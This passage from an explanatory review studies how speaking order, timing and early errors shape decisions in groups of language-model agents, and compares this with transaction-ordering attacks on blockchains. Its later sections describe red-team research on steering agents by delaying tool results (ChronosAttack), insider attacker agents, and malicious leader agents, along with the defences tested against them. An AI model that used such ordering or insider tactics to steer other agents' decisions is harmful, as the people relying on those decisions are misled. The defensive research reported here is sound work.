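This explanation fits less easily with a result from Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), who found in *Beyond Inefficiency* that going first helped even when both agents had a position before the debate began. They gave two agents opposite sides of a controversial topic and told each to convince the other. The agent that opened the debate won 68% to 69% of the time with Llama 3.1 405B, 66% with GPT-OSS 120B, and 58% to 62% with Mistral Small 24B.

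Part of this advantage may be mechanical, since the second speaker is the first to read an opposing argument and so has the first chance to concede. If both agents were equally likely to concede at every turn, the opener would get about 54% of the wins in debates as long as GPT-OSS's civil ones, which averaged 7.7 turns. That leaves much of the 66% unexplained, although the chance of conceding probably changes during a debate. The models may also have been only weakly committed to their positions, which came from the prompt rather than their own reasoning.

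### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe their main models as outdated and note that newer ones reason before answering. The most recent strong agent in the first-speaker study was a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

*CalBench* (2026) tests speaking order with newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. Agents with private calendars took turns to arrange meetings, each trying not to move its existing commitments. The first speaker gained no measurable advantage. Its schedule's penalty averaged 1.84 above that of the best possible schedule, compared with 1.86 for later speakers.

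Agents that spoke first lost more privacy. They scored 4.71 on a measure of how much the other agents learned about their calendars, while later speakers scored 3.78. First speakers often had to propose times before they knew what anyone else would reveal. This task doesn't test whether agents adopt the first speaker's answer to a question, because each agent knows its own calendar and has no reason to copy another's.

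Newer models usually keep their answer when they can solve the problem themselves. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tests models on difficult logic puzzles while a conversation partner pushes a different answer. Models gave in during 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of those about puzzles they couldn't. Maximum reasoning raised GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate on these puzzles from 24.4% to 98.1%. At that setting, neither it nor Claude-Sonnet-5 adopted a pushed answer in any of the 1,196 conversations tested.

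The experiment varied pressure, not speaking order, but it suggests when order effects should fade. An agent that speaks second and solves the problem itself has little reason to copy the first speaker. More reasoning had mixed effects on questions of opinion, where an agent can't verify an answer. The moral dilemmas are questions of this kind, so order effects on them may last longer as models improve.

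Differences in ability also influence a group, regardless of who speaks first. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) describes groups with 12 agents from a larger model and 12 from a smaller one in the same family, where each half started with its own label. The larger model's label won in 67% of trials with GPT-5 models, 81% with Claude 5, 67% with Gemma 4 and 83% with Qwen 3.5. When three models from different families competed, their win rates were much closer, at 39%, 36% and 25%. If a test of speaking order always puts the more capable model first, researchers could therefore mistake the effect of ability for an effect of position. Xu and colleagues avoided this by running every team in both orders.

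## When do early errors spread through model agents, and when are they corrected?

An early error tends to spread when later agents have only their predecessors' output, and to fade when they can consult the source or already know the answer. Timing also matters because it determines what an agent has seen before it chooses.

### A music market of language models

Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt the Music Lab with language models in place of listeners. They generated 48 new songs so that no model could have learned from its training data which ones were popular. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres. The agent chose four songs by title, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each one. Each recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

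The researchers ran 17 separate worlds for each of 13 models, with 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw no counts. In eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents each, every agent saw the counts next to titles listed in random order. In eight "strong influence" worlds of the same size, every agent saw the counts next to titles listed in order of popularity. The agents exchanged no messages and never revised a choice.

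The researchers measured each influenced world's distance from the independent one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i),

where p_i is song i's share of recommendations in the influenced world and q_i is its share in the independent one. D is 0 if all the shares match. To get a sense of the scale, suppose an influenced world gives all its recommendations to a few songs, in their usual proportions, and these songs had a combined share f in the independent world. Then D = ln(1/f).

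Under strong influence, D averaged 1.62 for the eight models that answered without reasoning first. D would have the same value if all the recommendations had gone to songs that received only 20% of independent agents' recommendations. For the five reasoning models, D averaged about 0.50, and the equivalent share is 61%. Ordering the titles by popularity increased divergence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6.

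The first 30 agents in a world could make at most 120 recommendations in total. Even so, their choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and all 13 under strong influence. The table gives correlations for five of these models. "Appeal" is the correlation between songs' shares in the influenced worlds and in the independent world, and "first 30" is the correlation between the first 30 agents' choices and those of all later agents in the same world.

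| Model | Weak: appeal | Weak: first 30 | Strong: appeal | Strong: first 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.375 | 0.758 | 0.317 | 0.876 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.349 | 0.925 | 0.149 | 0.986 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

A high "first 30" figure can occur without herding, because even in the independent worlds the models concentrated their recommendations on a few favourites, so the recommendations of any 30 agents would predict the rest fairly well. The low "appeal" figures are better evidence of herding. In the strong-influence worlds of Gemma 3 4B, later agents almost exactly reproduced the early ranking, which was only weakly related to what the model recommended when it saw no counts.

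Popularity in the human Music Lab moved back toward independent appeal over time, but the language models showed no such tendency overall. The change between the first and second half of a run varied in direction, and under strong influence it averaged close to zero. For a model like GPT-5, this may be partly because there was little to correct. Hashemi and colleagues also note that correction might still occur in longer runs.

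Models with higher scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, herded less. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The reasoning models scored much higher on average, so the data can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. If the trend continues, they should herd less on this task, but Hashemi and colleagues warn that harder tasks and social pressure could make capable models more susceptible.

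Having agents read 12 songs instead of four lowered the average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75, probably because the counts influence which songs an agent opens, and it can't recommend a good song it never opened. Making the models' answers less random by lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 didn't help, and the average divergence of the non-reasoning models rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75.

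On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as people did under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. Hashemi and colleagues treat this comparison as qualitative because the experiments differed. People listened to the songs, decided how many to try, and downloaded the ones they wanted, whereas the models read lyrics, always tried four songs, and made recommendations to others. Only a matched experiment with people could show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

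### Why a check at the end comes late

Agents in the music market could read the lyrics they were judging, but in many pipelines later agents never see the original source. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studies one such pipeline with four agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a report, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each agent reads only the previous one's output. After the researcher had finished, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures across 140 questions, shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

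In one example, a researcher agent reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst then calculates that costs rose by 8.3%, the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruption, and the reviewer approves the report, which is internally consistent. The 8.3% implies that the previous year's figure was $65.7 billion, so costs would have fallen by 4%. A program that looks up the report's numbers in the filing can't verify the 8.3% if the filing doesn't state a growth rate.

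Without access to the source, GPT-4o spotted 72.0% of the altered figures in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report. A program that compared numbers with the source detected 91.9% in the researcher's output and 67.1% in the final report. Part of this decline may be harmless, because agents sometimes leave figures out, which detectors then cannot flag. In a second experiment, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, 39% of the altered figures were missing from the final report even without any checks.

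That experiment compared three versions of the pipeline:

| | No checks | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that when to verify matters more than whether to verify, but the checks they compared differed in more than timing. The handoff checks gave the next agent the correct figure, while the final check could only flag errors because no agent ran after it. It could not remove them, so the difference of 2.3 points is probably due to chance. A fairer test would send a flagged report back to the writer with the same corrections.

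They also report that 89.3% of errors escaped the last handoff check and take this as a sign that late errors are nearly impossible to recover. But this percentage includes errors that earlier checks had already removed. Only 24.6% of the altered figures were still in the text at the last check, which flagged 10.7% of the original total, or about 43% of those that remained. By the same calculation, the first check flagged about 78% and the second about 74%. Errors do become harder to catch, but much less sharply than the reported figures suggest.

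In 87 of 266 interventions, catching the error removed the false figure, but the next agent left out the correct one. Singh and Pawar attribute most of the drop in quality scores to these omissions. The scores measured internal consistency and gave no credit for accuracy.

### When one mistake reaches every agent

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six popular frameworks for language-model agents by planting a single false notice about a change of data source in the instructions of the agent that starts the work. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some teams with a reviewer. The error spread one agent at a time in chains, but in star networks it reached all the workers at once after the hub adopted it.

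How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In the two star frameworks, a notice planted at the hub reached every agent, but one planted at a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

Their model describes the probability s_i(t) that agent i relies on the error in round t:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)·s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))·[1 − Π_j (1 − β·s_j(t))].

An agent can adopt an error from any agent whose messages it reads. Each message containing the error persuades it with probability β, and it later drops the error with probability δ. In a network where agents broadcast to each other, the fitted β was 0.37, so an agent that receives the error from three others adopts it with probability 1 − 0.63³, or 75%. This calculation treats the three messages as independent attempts at persuasion, even if all three senders got the error from the same source. The fitted δ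 never exceeded 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped the error.

Xie and colleagues derive a warning sign from this model: a small error grows at first if β·ρ(A) is greater than δ. The spectral radius of the network, ρ(A), measures how strongly messages circulate. In a one-way chain, no message returns to its sender, so ρ(A) is 0 and the formula predicts no growth. An error can still travel from the first agent to the last, so a low ρ(A) does not guarantee that a pipeline is safe.

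The near-total spread depended on how the error entered. Agents have little reason to question a system instruction, because it carries authority. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message. It affected the final output in at most 3.3% of runs with LangChain and 5% to 47% with MetaGPT, depending on the task.

They also argue that errors become harder to correct over time because later work builds on them. On average, 1.0 contaminated rounds came before an intervention at step 2, and 3.9 came before one at step 6. These averages indicate how much work might need redoing, but they don't measure whether late corrections failed more often.

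In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of giving an error to one agent and to all of them. They ran three Qwen models in six workflows on questions that require facts from several documents. When every agent that read the shared input received the same factual error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, as the other agents still had a clean input to work from.

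The effect of a shared error also depended on the workflow. With Qwen2.5-14B, the error lowered accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages widely, but only from 34% to 28% in a feedback workflow. The largest model was the most accurate before the error but still lost 21 to 33 percentage points in these workflows.

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how far errors would spread. For each agent, they estimated how changes in its sources alter its input and how changes in its input alter its output, then multiplied these effects along the workflow. In a chain where three agents pass on 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 of a change, 0.36 of it reaches the end. They used the method to rank experimental conditions by how strongly errors affected the final output. The average correlation with the measured ranking was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a model fitted directly from the source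 to the final output. The predicted sizes of the effects were only slightly more accurate than the direct model's, so the method is better at identifying the conditions most vulnerable to errors than at predicting how large the effects will be.

Agents can also reduce errors without a separate checking program. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as the Roman Empire, DNA and vaccines. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. In three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272 between the first agent and the last. But factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Later agents may have removed or softened true claims along with false ones. The unsupported-claims score also depends partly on how closely the wording of claims matches reference facts,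 so more conventional phrasing could lower it without correcting anything.

These agents probably knew a good deal about DNA before reading anyone's answer, whereas Singh and Pawar's writer had no way of knowing Boeing's costs. The groups that El and colleagues studied could also assess the questions for themselves, and they changed from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse.

### How early evidence redirects later searches

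Differences in when results arrive can lead agents to different evidence even if no agent makes a mistake. *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in single agents that answer questions by searching for documents. It did not test groups, but a lead agent that receives its assistants' results one by one faces the same problem.

Each agent received six documents one at a time. It also needed a seventh, missing document, and in the main experiment it had one search to find it. One question asked the agent to compare when two film directors died. In one run, the page naming K. Subash as a director arrived early, so the agent searched for his biography and found the date of his death. In another run, that page arrived after the agent had used its search to find out who the director was. When the page arrived, it supplied his name, but the agent never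 got the date of his death.

Ren and colleagues tested eight delivery orders for each question and ran each order twice. To remove the effect of the models' ordinary randomness, they subtracted the disagreement between repeats of the same order from the disagreement between different orders. When agents decided what to search for after only two documents, changing the delivery order added 11.6 to 23.8 percentage points of disagreement about which documents they retrieved. Showing the two documents in a fixed order made little difference, so the added disagreement came mainly from which documents had arrived.

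After all six documents had arrived, the order of arrival still added 5.5 to 14.7 points of disagreement about what the agents said they would search for next. In a version with a second search, arrival order added 10.4 points to the disagreement over everything an agent had retrieved, compared with 2.4 points for agents that had waited for all six documents before their first search.

Waiting often improved the answers too. On one set of comparison questions, it raised DeepSeek V4's accuracy from 59.5% to 89.8%. But in the version with two searches, agents that started early were slightly more accurate (43.6% vs. 40.9%). An early search can be worthwhile if the agent can search again later.

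An agent that must decide early can be unaffected by the order of documents only if it ignores useful evidence. Suppose there are four possible sets of documents, each requiring a different search, and all four contain the same two uninformative documents. If those two arrive first, the agent can't tell which set it has, so it chooses the right search for one set in four on average. To behave the same way under every order, it must choose its search with the same probabilities when more informative documents arrive first, so it still fails three times in four on average, even though those documents show which search it needs.

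Ren and colleagues' remedy, Confluent Evidence Acquisition, divides a question into subquestions and assigns documents to each. Work on a subquestion starts when all its documents have arrived, even if documents for other subquestions have not. If two subquestions both need the only available search, it goes to the one with the higher priority, which is fixed in advance.

The researchers prove that delivery order then can't change the probabilities of the agent's decisions, searches and answers. The guarantee requires a fixed plan, a search tool that always returns the same results for the same query, and a model whose possible responses depend only on the request it receives. It covers only consistency across delivery orders, so the answers can still be wrong.

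The fixed priority is essential. In a test where both subquestions usually needed the search, giving it to whichever subquestion was ready first added 21.6 points of disagreement about the documents retrieved, even though the order hardly affected each subquestion's request.

When a model wrote the plans itself, the method kept the effect of order within one percentage point. It was 12.6 points more accurate than early searching on one benchmark and 3.6 points more accurate on another, but no more accurate on a third. Most of these gains probably came from waiting, because only 51 of the 300 plans contained two subquestions, and for the others the method waited for every document. In a separate timed test on questions with two subquestions, the method took 26.5 seconds on average, compared with 27.3 seconds for the same program when it waited for everything.

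### Does herding survive more natural conversation?

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) argues that many reports of human-like social behaviour in language models are products of the experimental design. It audits 576 simulations from 350 papers against the six requirements that PIMMUR stands for. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another, and keep memories. Prompts should not dictate the behaviour under study (minimal control), agents should be unaware of the hypothesis, and comparisons with people should use real human data (realism). The audit found that 91.1% of the simulations broke at least one requirement. Six leading models identified an experiment's purpose from its instructions in 65.2% of cases.

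The paper also repeats a herding experiment in which Cho and colleagues told a model how many other agents had chosen each answer. In the new version, the model joined a round-table discussion and had to infer the others' opinions from what they said. It changed its answer less often, and in some settings the herding disappeared. Overall, the odds of a change were 1.54 times as high when the model was given the counts as when it joined the discussion. For example, if 40% of answers changed with the counts, about 30% would change in the discussion.

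This is a substantial reduction, but it doesn't show that the original herding was an artifact. A discussion conveys the others' choices less clearly than an exact count does, so the model may have herded less because it received a weaker signal. Herding in response to counts is also a real effect in any software that displays them. The critique mainly concerns claims about human society and is strongest when researchers use such results to predict how people would behave.

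The Music Lab study avoids part of the objection. Its counts came from the choices of earlier agents, not from numbers the researchers made up, and *The PIMMUR Principles* accepts indirect interaction through an environment that other agents have shaped. Awareness remains a concern, because models may recognise such a well-known experiment, but recognition alone would not easily explain the results. Newer models guess the purpose of experiments more often, so if recognition caused herding, the most capable models should have herded most. They herded least, and recognition might instead have helped them resist. Asking the models what they thought the study was testing would help settle this.

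The rule about minimal control is the most relevant to the pipeline experiments, although *The PIMMUR Principles* doesn't audit them. Singh and Pawar told their analyst to use only the researcher's output, and Xie and colleagues put the false notice in an agent's instructions. The agents therefore accepted the error partly because of how the experiments were designed. This limits what the results show about how readily the models accept false information, but many real pipelines give agents similar instructions and would pass on errors in the same way.

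The objection hardly affects Ren and colleagues' results. Their agents were answering ordinary questions with no social behaviour to imitate, and the repeated and reordered runs used the same instructions. Social influence also appeared in several of the debate experiments described earlier, in which agents exchanged full arguments, so it doesn't depend on showing agents only counts.

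## How can someone steer a group by controlling order or timing?

Someone who controls only the order or timing of messages can steer a group without changing any message, if the group's decision depends on order and they can work out which order favours the option they want. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied a different threat, in which an attacker intercepts an agent's incoming messages and writes instructions to mislead it. A content check could in principle catch those instructions, but it would find no altered text after an ordering attack.

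Ordering attacks differ in who holds the power.

| Who has the power | What they need | What they cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The scheduler | Control of the program, queue or moderator that assigns turns | Steer agents whose final answer doesn't depend on order |
| Someone who can delay messages | Access to a tool, link or queue, and delays too short to cause a time-out | Speed up, remove or change a message |
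| An agent that waits | A view of the others' answers before its own is due | Influence anyone who has already committed to an answer |
| An agent that gets in first | Speed, and readers who act on the first message | React to messages that come later |
| A leader that proposes the answer | The right to make the proposal on which the others vote | Pass an answer that too few others accept |

The scheduler has the most direct control. In the earlier example, ten agents start evenly split between 0 and 1, and each moves to the group's mean when it updates. By choosing the order of a fixed rotation, the scheduler can produce a consensus as low as 0.27 or as high as 0.73. A scheduler that can also withhold turns has far more power. If it updates only the agents that start at 0, those agents all hold values above 0.8 after two turns each, and no later averaging can bring the group below 0.8. When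 a language model moderates a discussion, a participant may gain some of this power by persuading the moderator to call on a particular speaker.

### Delaying authentic results

*ChronosAttack* (Moafi and Vashagh, 2026) studies an attacker who can only cause delays. An agent calls several tools at once, and the program passes each result to the language model as soon as that tool finishes. The attacker slows some of the tools, perhaps by competing for processor time or interfering with the queue of finished tasks. The attacker can't see the model's weights or change its prompt, and doesn't need to read the results.

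Suppose four tools finish after 50, 100, 150 and 200 milliseconds. An attacker who delays the first by 151 milliseconds puts its result last. Delaying the first three by 153, 102 and 51 milliseconds instead reverses the whole order, so the slowest tool's result arrives first even though the attacker hasn't sped it up.

The experiments used six invented decisions, each with three options and no correct answer, so they measured how much order could change a choice, not how often it caused a mistake. In one task, the agent chose among three tree-planting programmes after reading reports on equity, heat reduction, tree survival and cost. Qwen3-235B chose the programme favoured by the equity report in all 30 trials when that report came last and never when it came first, even though the prompt had told it not to treat arrival order as a sign of importance.

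The researchers first tested a fixed attack, choosing the target option and the order before seeing any decisions. The table shows how often (in percent) each model chose the target in the four newer tasks, first under the natural order and then under the attack.

| Model | Software release | Microgrid | Tree planting | Water supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57 → 93 | 80 → 90 | 3 → 3 | 100 → 100 |
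| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93 → 90 | 10 → 30 | 47 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 → 90 | 13 → 67 | 93 → 77 | 100 → 100 |

Only Qwen moved toward the target in every task. In the water supply task, the other three models already chose the target every time, so the attack could not move them any closer to it. A fixed order can also move a model away from the target. In an earlier task about cloud backup, it raised the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol chose the target from 0% to 83% but lowered Gemini's from 100% to 7%.

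An attacker who can watch the agent's decisions can search for a better order. Moafi and Vashagh ran all 24 orders of the tree-planting reports ten times each and picked the one that most often produced the target. In 30 fresh trials, this order raised the target rate from 0% to 60% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which the fixed order had not moved. Gemini's target rate rose from 37% to 100%. For Claude, which already favoured the target, the search found nothing better than the natural order.

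That search took 240 decisions per model. Six reports can be ordered in 720 ways, so trying every order would soon become impractical, but an attacker might find a good order without a full search. Moafi and Vashagh do not determine how few decisions would be enough.

The models ran with reasoning off or at a low setting. In the software task, the fixed attack raised how often Terra chose the target by 83 percentage points with reasoning off and by 37 at the low setting. Part of this difference arose because Terra chose the target more often with reasoning on, even without an attack. The experiments don't show whether longer reasoning would remove the effect.

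An earlier example comes from model training. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) changed only the order in which a model saw its training data. One method sorted the data by how badly the model did on each item, then picked alternately from the two ends. This lowered test accuracy by 2 to 80 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the number of items per training step.

### Defences that change the decision

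Moafi and Vashagh tested four defences, all of which take the reading order out of the attacker's hands:

- A barrier waits for every result, then shows them all together in a fixed order.
- Random ordering shuffles the results anew for each decision.
- An order vote asks for a decision under all 24 orders and accepts an option only if it gets at least 16 votes.
- Order-invariant synthesis has the model summarise each result in a separate call, then decide from the summaries in a fixed order.

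For each defence, the next table gives a case in which the target rate stayed above its natural level. All figures are percentages for the tree-planting task, and the attack is the order found by search.

| Defence | Model | Natural order | Attack, no defence | Attack with defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barrier | Gemini | 37 | 100 | 60 |
| Random ordering | Qwen | 0 | 97 | 40 |
| Order vote | Qwen | 0 | 97 | 70 |
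| Order-invariant synthesis | Terra | 0 | 60 | 3 |

The high rates in the last column would occur even without an attacker, because none of these defences uses the order in which results arrive. About half of the 24 orders led Qwen to the target, so shuffling often produced one of them. Given this near-even split, the vote chose the target 70% of the time and otherwise gave no decision.

Synthesis resisted steering best and needed only five or six model calls per decision, compared with five for the undefended agent and 24 for the vote. But it also changed decisions when nobody was attacking, switching about 30% of Gemini's choices from one option to another.

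A departure from the natural rate isn't necessarily a fault, though. The natural order is only the order in which the tools happen to finish, and these tasks have no right answer against which to judge whether one order leads to better decisions than another. Three of the defences also need someone to choose a fixed order or a voting threshold, and that person may gain some of the power the attacker loses.

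Moafi and Vashagh gave the models the same results in different orders, without delaying live tools or attacking a deployed system. Their experiments show that these models' choices depend on delivery order, but not that an outsider could cause the necessary delays in practice.

### Waiting and getting in first

An agent that waits to see everyone else's answers can tailor its own to get the result it wants. Suppose ten agents each report a number from 0 to 100 and a program takes the mean. If the first nine numbers add up to 450 and the last agent wants a mean of 53, it reports 80. Without seeing the other numbers, it could have raised the mean but not set it to a chosen value. Waiting also makes the agent harder to catch, because it can answer honestly whenever the result already suits it. Its influence is still limited, since even a report of 100 would raise the mean only to 55.

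*Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three honest GPT-4o agents tried to meet at one of 21 positions on a line within ten rounds. In some runs, a fourth agent tried to keep them apart. The honest agents met in 95% of runs without an attacker, 86% with an attacker given only a malicious prompt, and 83% with one trained to predict how the others would move. With 500 runs per condition, the difference between the two attackers could be due to chance.

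That insider had no timing advantage, since it saw the same positions as the honest agents and moved when they did. Its success came from what it said and where it stood. An insider that could see the others' new moves before making its own should do more damage, but the experiment didn't test this.

Being first works best against agents that stop looking once they have an acceptable offer. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), language-model agents bought from businesses that sent them proposals. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 100% of the time in some conditions, while second and third proposals often had selection rates between 0% and 7%. *PriceBench* (2026) describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. A business could exploit this bias by replying faster, without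 improving its offer or interfering with anyone else's.

First offers can also influence agents that keep looking. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the opening offer in a market anchored both buyers and sellers. For agents on the same side as the first offer, this was partly because they had to beat the current offer. Agents on the other side didn't have to, but their opening offers also clustered around the first one.

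An attacker has to know how the group uses its messages before choosing between the two tactics. Speaking first helps if later agents copy earlier ones, but among agents that take turns averaging, the first to update has the least weight.

### Front-running

The most developed ordering attacks are on blockchains, which are shared records that many computers, called nodes, keep in sync. Users submit transactions, which often wait in a public queue, the mempool, until one node puts a batch of them into the next block. The nodes must agree on the order because it can determine what each transaction does.

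Suppose a trading pool holds 1,000 coins and 1,000 tokens and sets its prices so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Ignoring fees, a user who pays 100 coins gets 90.9 tokens. If an attacker sees this order waiting and pays 100 coins first, the attacker gets the 90.9 tokens, and the user gets only 75.8 because the price has risen. The attacker then sells the tokens back for 118 coins, a profit of 18. Without the user's trade in between, the attacker would get back only the original 100 coins. This is called a sandwich attack because the attacker trades just before the victim (front-running) and again just after.

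The attacker needs to see the trade before it takes effect and get ahead of it. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) documented bots on the Ethereum blockchain that competed for earlier places by paying higher fees. In one contest, two bots pushed the fee rate from about 25 to 28.81 in less than a tenth of a second. The researchers traced at least $6 million in revenue to one easily measured kind of bot trading.

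"Flash Boys 2.0" observed that whoever assembles a block can directly take the profits available from ordering its transactions. It called the amount available "miner extractable value", after the miners who then produced Ethereum's blocks. If past blocks contain enough of it, miners may profit from rewriting them, so disputes over order can threaten the agreed record.

### When no fair order exists

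Ordinary consensus protocols don't prevent someone from steering a group by controlling the order of transactions, because they require all nodes to use the same order but don't restrict which order. *Order-Fairness for Byzantine Consensus* (Kelkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed an extra requirement that if a large enough share of the nodes receive transaction A before transaction B, the final order must put A before B.

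This is sometimes impossible even when every node is honest. Suppose three nodes receive transactions A, B and C in different orders:

| Node | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three nodes received A before B, two received B before C, and two received C before A. Any single order contradicts at least one of these majorities. Voting theorists call this cycle the Condorcet paradox. Kelkar and colleagues used it to prove that no protocol can guarantee their requirement together with ordinary agreement and progress when users' messages can take long enough to arrive.

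The Aequitas protocols put the transactions in a cycle into the same block and require only that none of them lands in a later block than it should. The nodes still agree on an order within the block, but any order there counts as fair. To do this, the nodes share the orders in which they received transactions and then agree on whose records to use.

This protection requires more honest nodes than agreement alone. With unpredictable delays and f dishonest nodes, Aequitas needs more than 4f/(2γ − 1) nodes, where γ is the share of nodes that must receive one transaction before another for the protection to apply. If γ = 0.8 and 15 nodes are dishonest, Aequitas needs at least 101 nodes, while ordinary consensus needs 46.

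An attacker can also create cycles on purpose. Vafadar and Khabbazian (2023), in *Condorcet Attack Against Fair Transaction Ordering*, showed that a user can create one with as few as two transactions, even if all the nodes are honest. Suppose three nodes all receive transaction X before Y. The attacker times two more transactions, P and Q, so that the nodes receive the four in the orders XYPQ, QXYP, and PQXY. Majorities then receive X before Y, Y before P, P before Q, and Q before X. All four transactions end up in one block, where the protocol no longer guarantees that X comes before Y, even though every node received X first.

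Large cycles also slow the system down. *Breaking Cycles for Scalable Fair Ordering in Blockchain Systems* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that sorts transactions in small clusters instead of resolving each cycle as a whole. With 101 nodes, it took 180 milliseconds, compared with 779 for Themis, an earlier fair-ordering system. In a simulated attack, the furthest any transaction moved from its proper place fell from 301 positions to 34. Sorting by timestamp would avoid cycles, but *Proof-Carrying Fair Ordering* (2025) warns that inaccurate clocks and false timestamps make this unreliable.

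### How deployed protections have worked

Most blockchains in use rely on simpler protections that either hide waiting transactions or restrict who can jump the queue. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) searched three years of data, up to June 2026, for sandwich attacks on transactions that were supposed to be protected.

| Blockchain | Protection | Weakness found | Sandwich attacks |
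| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solana | Only upcoming block producers receive transactions | Exposure through some of those producers and, later, through trading applications | 28.0 million |
| Tron | First come, first served | Fast bots apparently overtook trades they saw in the public queue | 38,567 |
| Ethereum | Users can submit transactions privately | Auctions revealed details of some trades | 30,607 |
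| Base | One operator orders a private queue | A bug exposed waiting trades, and some victims were predictable | 1,889 |
| Arbitrum | One operator orders a private queue | None | 0 |
| Monad | Only upcoming block producers receive transactions | None | 0 |

The attackers made more than $346 million after fees, nearly all of it on Solana. The counts can't be used to rank the protections, because the blockchains differ in how much trading they carry and how long they have existed. Monad, for example, had been running for only about seven months. Heimbach and colleagues also counted only bots that attacked repeatedly, and they caution that finding no attacks doesn't mean attacks are impossible.

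Tron's result shows the limit of serving transactions in order of arrival, which stops attackers from buying a place in the queue but rewards whoever has the fastest connection. In April 2025, Arbitrum tried to end this race for speed by auctioning a 200-millisecond head start, one minute at a time. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025) reports that three bidders won 99.74% of the auctions and that about 30% of the transactions sent with the head start failed.

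Even so, Heimbach and colleagues found no persistent sandwich attacks on Arbitrum. A likely reason is that the auction winner gets priority but can't see the waiting transactions. The winners mostly used their head start to profit from price differences between exchanges.

Encryption aims to hide transactions from everyone, including the node that orders them. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes a design in which nodes fix the order of encrypted transactions before a group of key holders decrypts them. Sealing agents' answers until all of them are in works on the same principle. But encryption does nothing against attacks that don't depend on seeing a particular victim's trade. *Reveal, Correct, Then Pay* (2026) finds that it can even help such attacks, partly by shielding them from trades that would correct the price.

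Ethereum is also changing how the nodes that propose blocks deal with the specialist builders that assemble them. Both currently rely on trusted intermediaries, and an upgrade called Glamsterdam will build the exchange into the protocol. This reduces the need to trust intermediaries, but builders will still choose the order of transactions within their blocks. The upgrade went live on a test network on 6 October 2026, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026). EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reports that developers have scheduled another test for 15 December but haven't set a date for the main network.

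### Doing without a leader

Some groups of language-model agents borrow another feature of blockchains, a leader that proposes an answer for the others to accept or reject. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, identify two ways a bad leader can do harm. It can make proposals that nobody accepts, so the group has to start again with a new leader, or it can win approval for a mediocre answer. If seven agents each accept any answer at least as good as their own, a leader with the fourth-best answer gets four votes and wins.

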